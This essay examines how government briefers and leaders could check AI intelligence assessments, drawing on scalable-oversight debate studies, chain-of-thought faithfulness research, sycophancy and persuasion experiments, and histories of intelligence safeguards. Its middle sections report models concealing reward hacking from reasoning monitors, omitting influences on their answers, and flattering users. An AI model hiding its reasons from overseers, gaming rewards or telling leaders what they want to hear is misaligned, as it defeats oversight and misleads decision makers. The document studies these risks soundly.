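The agency can score the system on events more common than invasions, such as border skirmishes or troop movements, and assume that its skill carries over. That assumption is reasonable if the same signs precede both, but governments that mean to invade may take much more trouble to hide it. The briefer should know which events the score covers, because "right 95% of the time" could refer almost entirely to weeks in which nothing happened.

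The score also depends on having correct answers to compare with. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports an audit by Yale faculty and graduate researchers of leading physics tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's published scores were 32% on one test of research problems and 47% on the physics part of another. The auditors found that the tests were broken and that the best models were close to the top of the scale. A briefer who had relied on the published scores would have trusted the models far too little.

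Political forecasts are harder to score than answers to physics problems. If 200 soldiers cross a border one night and leave the next morning, one analyst may call it an invasion and another a raid. The agency should write down the scoring rule before the system makes its forecast, and someone with no stake in the system's reputation should apply it.

### Two models argue before a judge

When there is no useful record, a briefer could ask two AI models to argue for opposite answers and see which argument is more convincing. This may work if lying is harder than exposing a lie, because a briefer who knows less than either model would then still tend to choose the true answer.

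*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate between AI models using questions about short stories. The debaters had read the story and the judges had not, but the judges could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

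Later that year, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported less encouraging results. All the judges were AI models. Debate beat a setup in which a single adviser argued for an answer that might be wrong. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge could not see, but results were mixed on other tasks, such as mathematics.

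The models in both experiments are now old, and stronger debaters may be better at exposing errors or at defending them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested a more political subject by asking people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 10% over a single AI adviser. It helped people with mainstream views more than sceptics, which is a problem for a briefer whose leader already doubts the official view. The judges were correct about 70% of the time.

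Debate about a story works partly because a genuine quotation can settle the matter, which isn't possible when the question is whether an army will invade in 60 days. Two models can also share a mistaken assumption, which would then go unchallenged in the debate.

A judge who is right 88% of the time after hearing a debate also shouldn't overrule a system that is right 95% of the time on the same kind of question. The briefer would do better to keep the system's answer and use the debate to find weaknesses to investigate. If one debater says the whole case rests on a single informant, the staff can check that claim regardless of who wins the debate.

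### Are the reasons the real reasons?

Leaders ask for reasons. When Brent Scowcroft asked the president's briefer "Why do you think that?", the briefer could describe how the analysts had reached their view. An AI system will also answer that question, and many models write out their reasoning before giving a conclusion, but the written reasoning can leave out what actually produced the answer.

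Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that a model's explanation can omit something that changed its answer. They slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the rest, someone reading the explanation would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint.

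Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives more recent evidence from a study of reward hacking, which means getting a good grade in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. In one small training run, the grading process put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its answers. Words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

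A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought that the problem had more than halved when it had grown by a quarter. In a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and not part of any model Google released, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's systems hide their reasons. But they show how a well-meant correction can make the reasoning less informative. An agency could repeat the mistake by training its model to stop mentioning what the president would like to hear. The model might learn to leave the president's wishes out of its reasoning while still slanting the estimate toward them.

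Reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile, because even at the end of Google's run the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks there. If a system writes that it is relying on a cable from 2015, the briefer learns something important. But reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Some models are also better than others at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored all later models on a test of this ability, and that nobody knew it was so good at this when Google released it, because the test did not exist yet.

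The staff can test a stated reason by removing the evidence for it. Suppose the system estimates a 30% chance of invasion and cites a cable about reservists as the main reason. The staff delete the cable and run the question again several times. If the estimate falls to 12%, the cable mattered. If it stays at 30%, either the cable had little influence or other evidence supported the same estimate, and they can remove that evidence too to find out which.

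Until somebody has done this, the briefer should not tell the leader "it thinks so because of the reservists". It is safer to say that the system cited the reservists, that the cable is genuine, and that nobody has tested how much the cable affected the estimate. People often misjudge their own reasons too, so a human analyst's explanation deserves some of the same caution. But the briefer usually knows the analyst and has learned over years when that person's explanations are reliable.

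### Which check fits which question?

The strongest check depends on what the leader has asked.

| Question | Best available check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Does this cipher have a weakness? | Formal proof or a working demonstration | Whether it affects the government's own systems |
| Has an intruder used the weakness against us? | Specialists examine the network records | Evidence that the intruder planted or erased |
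| Will this currency collapse within six months? | Track record on similar currencies | Whether conditions have changed since the scored cases |
| Will one nuclear power invade another? | Track record on more common crises | Whether that record applies |
| Does this president want war? | Source checks, and forecasts of what he will do next | The judgement of intent itself |
| Should the government reveal the weakness? | Source checks on the expected consequences | The choice between them |

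A briefer with enough time can often vouch for the answers to the first three questions nearly as firmly as for a good human analyst's work, and sometimes more firmly. The last question needs a decision that no check can replace, made by someone accountable for it.

Judgments about whether a nuclear power will invade or what a president intends are the hardest to vouch for, because the system can pass every check and still be wrong. Its citations could all be accurate, experts could find its argument reasonable, it could have an excellent record on border skirmishes, and it could win the debate. None of this would show that it understood what a particular dictator meant to do next. Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't help much, since none of them tests that understanding. A briefer can still vouch for the sources and tell the leader that nobody has been able to test the inference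 drawn from them. Unless there is other reason to think the system is better at such questions, the leader should give its view no more weight than that of a good human specialist who has read the same reports.

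## Should leaders question the AI directly?

A leader may want to question the system directly if nobody can test its assessment of a foreign president's intentions. Politicians such as Peter Kyle and Ulf Kristersson have already consulted chatbots on their own.

There is a good case for letting leaders question the AI directly. A leader who reads the system's own answer sees any caveat that a summary might have dropped. The leader could also ask follow-up questions without waiting for specialists to reply. For example, the system could immediately estimate how the chance of invasion would change if two allied battalions arrived at the border, and then if four did. And the leader would no longer have to correct for a briefer who leans hawkish or wants to stay needed.

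Speed is a weaker reason to let leaders question the AI directly than it seems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and John F. Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. A president in that position could hardly wait for a briefer to consult specialists. But the paper also quotes Robert Kennedy, who thought that if the administration had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course. Questioning the AI directly would give a president more of the 20 minutes to think, but it would not extend the deadline.

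Anyone judging the AI should compare it with real human briefers, who are not neutral. Leaders choose advisers partly for loyalty, and an official who saw Jeffrey Kruse lose his job after his agency contradicted the president about Iran has a strong reason to soften bad news. Loyalty can also help, because a leader may accept a warning from a trusted adviser that they would dismiss from a stranger. But an AI system that flattered the leader a little might still be better than some human briefers.

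### Leaders who went around their analysts

In May 1940, twelve days after Winston Churchill became prime minister, codebreakers at Bletchley Park broke the Enigma key that the German air force used most. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2010) describes how their work reached Churchill in locked boxes. Only he had a key to them, and his private office did not know what was inside.

Seeing the originals had advantages. Commanders normally received a paraphrase, which protected the source, but Churchill once sent General Wavell the full translation of a message because he wanted Wavell to know exactly what the Germans were planning, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). Churchill's interest also helped the codebreakers. In October 1941 four of them, including Alan Turing, wrote to him to ask for more staff and money. He ordered that they get everything they wanted "on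 extreme priority", and the shortages began to ease, though the head of MI6, Stewart Menzies, rebuked one of the four for wasting 15 minutes of the prime minister's time.

The decrypts were less useful for deciding what to do. By January 1941 they showed that Germany was preparing to attack Greece, and the War Cabinet agreed unanimously to help the Greeks, however hopeless the task might be. Germany and its allies overran the country in April. More than 30,000 British, Australian and New Zealand troops escaped to Crete, where decrypts again revealed a planned attack, this time from the air. Churchill had the actual texts sent to the commander, General Freyberg. But the Secret Intelligence Service told Freyberg not to act on them without a second source, in case the Germans realised that Britain was reading their messages. He had none, so on Gilbert's account he could not concentrate his defences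 at the airfield where the Germans planned to land. The island fell, and the Germans took more than 12,000 prisoners.

Churchill never removed the intermediary entirely. The boxes contained summaries and Bletchley's own assessments as well as decrypts, so he could compare the originals with other people's interpretations. *Reports show fruits of cracking Enigma code* (Ward, 1994) describes files from 1943 to 1945 in which Menzies summarised the material for Churchill in green ink.

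Joseph Stalin also liked to read his agents' raw reports. War History Online, a popular history site, says he searched them for evidence that fitted his belief that Hitler would not attack, and ignored people better qualified to interpret them. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. The site says Churchill's similar habit caused problems too. Churchill had less reason to regret it, perhaps because he kept the assessments beside the originals.

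The Pentagon's separate handling of Iraq reporting before 2003 was closer to Stalin's practice. Policy officials under Douglas Feith had a small team reread raw reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The team concluded that the links were much stronger than the CIA believed, and in September 2002 it briefed senior White House staff. The briefing included a slide criticising the intelligence agencies' methods, which the team had left out when it briefed the CIA's director a month earlier. It also stated as fact that Mohamed Atta, one of the September 2001 hijackers, had met an Iraqi intelligence officer in Prague. The 9/11 Commission later found that the evidence did not support this claim.

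Feith's officials gained a second reading of material that they thought the agencies had dismissed too quickly. Wanting one was defensible, given how badly the agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons. But the White House lost the chance to hear the CIA's specialists answer the criticism. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that the officials' work was legal but inappropriate, because it gave decision makers conclusions that conflicted with the agencies' consensus without making the disagreement clear.

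### A model for the Oval Office

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that presidents will soon have their own AI adviser. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer studying at Harvard, thinks a president could not go without one for long while company bosses and the president's own subordinates used AI to make decisions.

His "Presidential Model" has a hub, which is the screen the president uses, and separate AI agents that draw on classified and unclassified data. The agents could match the Cabinet, with one each for State, Defense and the Treasury, or they could have different jobs, such as briefing, legal analysis and arguing against a plan. Each would keep its own store of data, so if the briefing agent invented a fact about an adversary, the others might never see it. Separate agents would also make it easier to trace a mistake to the agent that made it.

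This design still has an intermediary, but it is software. The hub has to turn the agents' work into the few paragraphs that the president reads, and it could drop a caveat as easily as an editor working overnight. Because the agents run on the same model, they could share errors even with separate data. A president who saw the State, Defense and Treasury agents agree might think that three departments had reached the same view.

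The law would restrain a president less than it restrains an agency. Most limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says do not legally bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still prevent the president from using the model for unlawful surveillance of Americans. The Presidential Records Act may require the White House to keep some of the questions and answers, and Congress could refuse to fund a model that did not save them. A president might still claim executive privilege over their contents.

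It is less clear whether a president may simply do what the model recommends. Justice Department lawyers have long held that a president can't delegate certain decisions, such as whether to approve a bill. But a president who signed every bill the model recommended would still be signing them personally. DiNapoli asks whether the Constitution nevertheless requires independent judgement, and leaves the question open. A court would struggle to enforce such a duty because it would have to establish how much thought the president had given the decision.

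### Sycophancy and the leader's own assumptions

DiNapoli mentions in passing that sycophancy could create an echo chamber at the top of government. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how leaders judge their adversaries, considers this the central danger. In Time (2026), she warned that AI may present leaders' own assumptions back to them as authoritative analysis.

The closest test of her argument comes from Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people start with a narrower guess, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, participants told a chatbot their current guess, said how confident they were, and received another sequence that obeyed the rule.

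| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses, and people finished more confident than they began. Yet a sequence such as 8-10-12 does fit the rule, so a fact-checker would have found nothing wrong with it.

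The same thing could happen with intelligence reports. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that a foreign president is bluffing. Two thirds of the reports about him would point to a bluff if he were bluffing, and one third if he were not, so each report that points to a bluff doubles the odds and each one that points the other way halves them. If the system picks nine reports typical of a bluffer, about six will point to a bluff and three will not. The leader's odds rise from 3:2 to

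3/2 × 2⁶ × (1/2)³ = 12,

or 12 to 1, which is a probability of 92%. A leader who had started out 60% sure that the man meant to invade, and received nine reports typical of an invader, would end up 92% sure of that instead. Neither leader has reasoned badly. Each has only assumed that the system chose the reports without regard to what they already thought.

A game with numbers has low stakes, and a leader with strong views about a rival might be harder to sway in either direction. The results also suggest that telling the system to disagree may not solve the problem. People who saw contradictory sequences found the rule about half as often as people who saw random ones. A leader needs a fair sample of the evidence, which a system that always argues the other side doesn't provide.

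Sycophancy also affects the answers themselves, to a degree that depends heavily on the AI's instructions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had GPT-5.4-mini answer factual questions, then challenged it repeatedly in favour of a wrong answer. Under this pressure, it was right 59.6% of the time with no special instructions, 81.9% when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement and change its answer only for a good reason, and 8.7% when told to validate the user. This is a small model, and larger ones may do better.

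In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the chatbot. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the version with no special instructions. A president who found the system disrespectful could have somebody change its instructions the same day. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, which is some evidence against the idea that a flattering chatbot is more likely to change its users' opinions. However, only about 50 people used each version, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

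Larger experiments on personal disputes did find an effect. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies with 1,604 participants, in which people who received sycophantic answers about a conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. A leader in a dispute with another head of government might be in a similar position. Warning people doesn't seem to help much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people, in which a label saying the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it less but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they thought they were.

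### Could an AI talk a leader into something?

An AI system could also argue a leader out of the right answer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. So a leader who questions the system may end up more convinced than one who reads its assessment, even if the evidence is the same.

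The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, but they became less accurate when they did so. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, though. Another model that was told to make things up became less accurate but no more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people fear most, added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect.

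AI can now beat very good human persuaders in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues and had weeks to prepare. The debaters moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching.

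People could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. The share of inaccurate claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought the other side had made things up. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate than the humans, so persuasive AI doesn't have to be inaccurate. Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that doesn't help a leader who has to decide the same afternoon.

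These models were instructed to persuade, and a system built to advise should not be. The participants were also strangers typing to each other, and a briefer who has known the president for years might be more persuasive than a human debater was. But if the briefer and the system disagree in front of the president, the president may well side with the system even when it is wrong.

### The same question, asked three ways

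In the earlier example of the 30% invasion forecast and its caveat about sources, the president might believe that the would-be invader is bluffing. There seems to be no experiment comparing the ways the president could hear the forecast and caveat, so we have to compare them using evidence about their parts.

| Arrangement | What the president gains | What is most likely to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
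| Briefer only | Someone who knows what the system has and hasn't been tested on | The briefer softens the 30% or loses the caveat, and follow-up answers come late |
| President alone with the AI | The original wording and immediate answers | The president's questions steer the answers, and nobody notices |
| President questions the AI with a briefer present | Both | The briefer stays silent, or repeats the AI's view as a second opinion |

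A president questioning the system alone might type, "He's bluffing, isn't he? What are the signs?" The system could list six genuine signs of a bluff, and the president would leave more confident than before. If the president then asked whether the neighbour's government would survive, the answer would not show that the system had never been tested on that kind of question.

A briefer in the room could deal with both problems. They could ask the system for signs that the man is *not* bluffing, and point out that its track record covers invasions, not the survival of governments. They could also bring a written copy of the 30% figure, from a run made before the president typed anything. If the figure fell to 15% during the conversation, the briefer could ask what new evidence had lowered it. If there was none, the president should go back to 30%.

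This works only if the briefer has a view that did not come from the system. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 experts analysed data with the help of an AI agent and made a policy recommendation. For four of their decisions, the evidence supported either choice, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The experts went along with the agent 86% of the time. More than half thought of the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A briefer who had prepared with the same system might also repeat its arguments without saying where they came from, and the president could then mistake the briefer's agreement with the system for a second opinion.

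The briefer also has to be willing to interrupt. Correcting a president in the middle of an enjoyable conversation is harder than handing over a document, and an adviser chosen for loyalty may not try. If the president is known to punish bad news, a written estimate that the briefer can't alter may do more good than having the briefer in the room.

A president can safely be alone when asking the system a factual question, such as how far the border is from the capital or what a treaty says, because staff can check the answer afterwards. Questions about an adversary's intentions are the worst to ask alone, because the president usually has a theory already and no later check will show whether the answer merely reflects that theory. For those questions, the president should have someone in the room who wrote down their own view before consulting the system, and the president should read that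 view before typing the first question.

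## Which institutional safeguards have held up?

Few advisers will correct a president mid-conversation, and a president can replace one who does. Governments have therefore tried to build candour into their institutions. Curlee, who used to brief the vice president, calls candour at that level "a structural achievement". Analysts deliver bad news because the rules require it, an ombudsman backs them up, and their jobs don't depend on what they conclude.

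Some of these safeguards have stopped a government from acting on a mistake. Others only recorded the mistake, so people could find out afterwards who had been right. That record can help the next leader, but it comes too late for the one making the decision.

### Why quiet successes are missing

Most public evidence about safeguards comes from inquiries into disasters, which makes the safeguards look worse than they are. Suppose a review unit encounters 20 dangerous assumptions and corrects 15 of them. Avoided wars don't prompt inquiries, so the public hears only about the five assumptions the unit failed to correct.

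A successful warning can look like a failure. Martin Herem, the commander of Estonia's armed forces, reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job description, because if the chief warned of an invasion and the army's preparations deterred it, people would complain about a false alarm (Riehle, 2025, *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*).

An agency can correct for some of this by checking all its old judgements, not just the disastrous ones. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee did so in 1951. Of its 36 assessments of communist intentions since 1947, 25 had proved correct, three were wrong, and the other eight could not yet be judged. But the committee had missed the Berlin blockade and North Korea's attack on the South, and it admitted wording some judgements so loosely that they left a wide margin for error. The CIA tried similar studies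 in the 1950s but never arrived at a clear success rate.

Mandel and Irwin (2021) report in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations still don't track how accurate their forecasts are. An AI system that logs every forecast would make tracking much easier, but someone would still have to list the crises it was never asked about.

### Do written standards make analysis more accurate?

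After the September 2001 attacks and the mistakes about Iraq's weapons, Congress required the intelligence agencies to adopt common standards. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive that contains the seven probability bands, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also follow nine tradecraft rules, such as describing the quality of sources, separating evidence from assumptions, and considering alternatives.

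ODNI grades a random sample of reports every year. Two reviewers score each report from 0 to 3 on each rule and agree on a grade, which a third reviewer checks. But because accuracy is hard to determine, they normally leave out the eighth rule, that judgements should be accurate, so a report can get top marks and still be wrong.

*ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. Riehle cites research in which different people's grades varied widely, which suggests that people don't apply the standards consistently. There is little evidence on whether good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. In 2010 a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency said the agency's reports were steadily getting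 better at meeting the standards, but this shows only that analysts had learned to follow them. ODNI tested accuracy for a 2016 review of naval intelligence, and found that 87% of the wider community's predictions were accurate, compared with 56% of the navy's. There is no comparable figure from before the directive, so these results can't show whether it improved accuracy.

Analysts can be accurate without the American rules. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored more than 1,500 forecasts by a Canadian unit and found them well calibrated. According to Riehle, only 80% of the unit's forecasts were clear enough to score. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) warned against comparing these analysts with the experts in earlier studies, who had done much worse. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) argues that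 the American directive helped modestly, mostly by making different agencies' reports easier to compare.

The directive also doesn't bind the people analysts work for. It didn't exist yet in March 2005, but it wouldn't have stopped a general in Baghdad from deleting a graph on Curlee's laptop that showed attacks rising. He then had her print what was left because he would be speaking to the president in an hour.

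But it does help readers notice when something is missing. In July 2026 the White House released a three-page CIA note claiming that China's Communist Party had decided in 2018 to defeat Donald Trump. The note had no date, serial number, authoring office or description of its sources. Finished reports normally contain all of these, so Curlee could point to each gap. Officials can also use the standards to justify withdrawing analysis, as the CIA did with its 19 retractions in February 2026.

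High grades will mean less when AI writes the reports, because a language model can add a polished discussion of alternatives and uncertainty to any conclusion, including a false one. But a model's accuracy is easier to test than an analyst's, at least on questions that come up often, because an agency can ask the model hundreds of them. ODNI should start grading reports for accuracy, which it does not do now.

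### The bureau that was right about the tubes

Recorded dissent is meant to stop agencies from agreeing on a text that hides their disagreement. In October 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau, INR, correctly dissented, saying there was no compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

INR is far smaller than the CIA, and its analysts often stay on one subject for many years. It answers to the secretary of state, so the CIA's director could not overrule it. On the aluminium tubes, it accepted the doubts of the Energy Department's engineers, who knew how centrifuges work. The Energy Department still joined the majority in judging that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. INR did not dissent from the mistaken judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

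That agreement is one reason the dissent changed so little. A leader who accepted everything INR said about the nuclear programme could still believe that Iraq had two other kinds of banned weapon. The administration had also made its public case against Iraq before the agencies finished the estimate, and the published version did not name INR.

INR had more success with Colin Powell's February 2003 speech to the United Nations. Its analysts marked dozens of claims in the draft as weak, and most were removed. The claim about aluminum tubes stayed in, though Powell did say that experts disagreed about the tubes. INR kept some errors out of the speech, but on the war as a whole it only put an objection on record.

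Dissent would still be useful against a superhuman system, even if the dissenters were usually wrong. Suppose the system answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. A small bureau objects to ten of its answers, including three of the five wrong ones. Seven of its ten objections are mistaken, but an objection raises the chance that the system is wrong from 5% to 30%, which is a good reason to look again. When the bureau doesn't object, the chance falls to two in 90, or about 2%. This works only if the bureau has its own sources or specialists. If it puts the same documents into the same model, it will miss the same errors.

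### Team B

Competing teams are supposed to challenge a settled view. In the 1960s the CIA underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, and by the mid-1970s critics thought the agency was still underestimating the Soviet threat. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders write their own assessments from the same secret evidence. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet aims and was led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. Its members included Daniel Graham, who had defended the low count of enemy forces in Vietnam.

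Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had about 235. It found no evidence that they had deployed a non-acoustic system for detecting submarines, but suggested that they might have done so anyway. Reasoning like this makes a claim impossible to disprove, because it treats a lack of evidence as a sign that the enemy is hiding something.

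Raymond Garthoff, a historian who had worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, later concluded that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates were wrong, and that the errors always overstated the Soviet threat. A CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates had also overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces, so Team B was pushing leaders further into an error they were already making.

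The main fault was how officials chose the team. The team wrote in its own report that officials had deliberately picked people known for a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat, and the Senate Intelligence Committee complained in 1978 that the team represented only one part of the range of opinion. An agency could repeat this mistake in minutes by instructing an AI model to assume the worst about an adversary. An agency that wants a competing analysis should also run one that assumes the best, use the same evidence for both, and score their predictions later. The difference between the two analyses would show the leader how much the conclusion depends on the starting assumption rather than the evidence.

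### Israel's devil's advocates

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel, whose military intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. Afterwards military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its prevailing assessments. People call it *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers can question any assessment and send their papers to senior decision makers.

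The unit still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, concluded that military intelligence had believed for years that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war. Military intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for a mass attack but thought the group could not carry it out. In July 2023, according to *The New York Times*, an analyst in the signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary.

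Public accounts leave it unclear how hard the devil's advocates argued against the assumption, but the safeguard did not prevent the surprise. One failure in 50 years of mostly secret work can't show that the unit is useless. The analyst's warning is still informative, because it came from someone who had no duty to disagree but had noticed a specific fact that did not fit the assumption.

In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups thought more originally when a member really disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A listener can learn from a devil's advocate's arguments, but not from the mere fact that they object, since they would object whether the assessment was right or wrong.

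An AI devil's advocate would have the same weakness, and it could attach an objection to every item in the daily briefing book until nobody read them. It would be better to give a second AI system the evidence without the first system's conclusion. If the two disagree, the staff can check where they differ. If they agree, the leader has slightly more reason to trust the answer.

### What an ombudsman can do

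Analysts can complain to an ombudsman when their managers distort the analysis. Robert Gates created the CIA's ombudsman office in 1992, after former colleagues at the Senate hearings on his appointment as director accused him of politicising intelligence.

The office faced a serious test before the Iraq war, when an analyst complained about a 2002 paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda. The ombudsman investigated and later told senators that the administration's "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in his 32 years at the agency. The complaint led to a useful record of the pressure but did little to reduce it.

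The fullest public test came in 2020, when analysts from several agencies complained about how officials were handling intelligence on Russian and Chinese interference in that year's presidential election. Barry Zulauf, the intelligence community's ombudsman, describes the case in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (2021). The analysts had gone to their managers first, and almost all said this had not helped.

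The findings, which ODNI (2021) sent to the Senate on 6 January 2021, criticised both officials and analysts. Talking points for officials in March 2020 had misrepresented the agencies' views, and Zulauf found nobody who admitted writing them. Richard Grenell, the acting director of national intelligence, delayed a memo on election threats for weeks, and edits to it appeared politically motivated. Some China analysts were also reluctant to have their work brought forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies and didn't want to help it.

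That October, two senior officers wrote a memo arguing that China might have tried to influence the election. CIA managers pressed officers on loan to the National Intelligence Council to withdraw their support for it. Those officers would eventually have to return to the CIA, but the council still published the memo. The key judgements of ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021) also included one of the minority views, in which the national intelligence officer for cyber disagreed with the majority about China.

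Zulauf also had ODNI's standards office grade the finished reports in the usual way, and the office found no sign of politicisation. The pressure had affected what was delayed, rewritten or left out, which graders can't detect when they see only the final text.

Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket when he told the director, John Ratcliffe, that Ratcliffe and other leaders had broken the law and the agencies' own directives. He didn't need the letter, because Ratcliffe released the report unchanged. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Ratcliffe blamed the politicisation on pressure against analysts who held the alternative view of China. Zulauf's report did find such pressure, but some of its other findings were about Ratcliffe himself.

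The report came two months after the election, too late to prevent the misleading statements it recorded. The council's memo is a better example of prevention, since officials tried to suppress a minority view and failed, though the council deserves much of the credit for that.

### What remains of these offices in 2026?

In December 2020 Congress wrote the CIA's ombudsman into law. The U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* requires the ombudsman to survey the agency's staff every year, investigate complaints, and watch for unjustified changes of view on subjects where politicisation is likely. Congress must receive a list of those subjects every three months. The office still exists in law, and the U.S. Code now also requires an annual survey of objectivity across all the intelligence agencies.

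The community-wide ombudsman still works inside the director's office and, as Curlee and Feinberg point out, answers to the same leaders who might be applying the pressure. The safeguard worked in 2021 because Zulauf was ready to lose his job and Ratcliffe chose not to interfere.

The National Intelligence Council has held up less well. Bill Pulte, a housing regulator who became acting director of national intelligence in June 2026, dismissed at least 21 of its career staff, according to Curlee and Feinberg. That July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a "hollowing out" of the council. Pulte's successor, Jay Clayton, has started to reverse some of Pulte's changes. Palmer reports that Clayton cancelled a plan to turn the office of the official in charge of the President's Daily Brief into a private dining room. But Clayton needs analysts to rebuild the council, and Intelligence Online's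 *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) reported in November that the CIA was reluctant to lend them.

An ombudsman would have a harder job with AI analysis. Zulauf's inquiry began because people saw their drafts change and objected. If an official rewrote a model's instructions so that it played down one country's interference, perhaps no analyst would know what the earlier answer had been. The ombudsman would need access to the logs and the right to rerun the old instructions and compare the results.

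### When the sensors contradicted the computer

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president on board. Officers contacted the radar stations and checked the data from the warning satellites, found no missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that the alarm was false. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system.

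There was another false alarm on 3 June 1980. Displays at the bomber and missile command in Nebraska showed two missiles, then 220, and bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense for a real attack, and again the sensors had detected nothing. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip that had been putting random 2s into messages where there should have been zeros.

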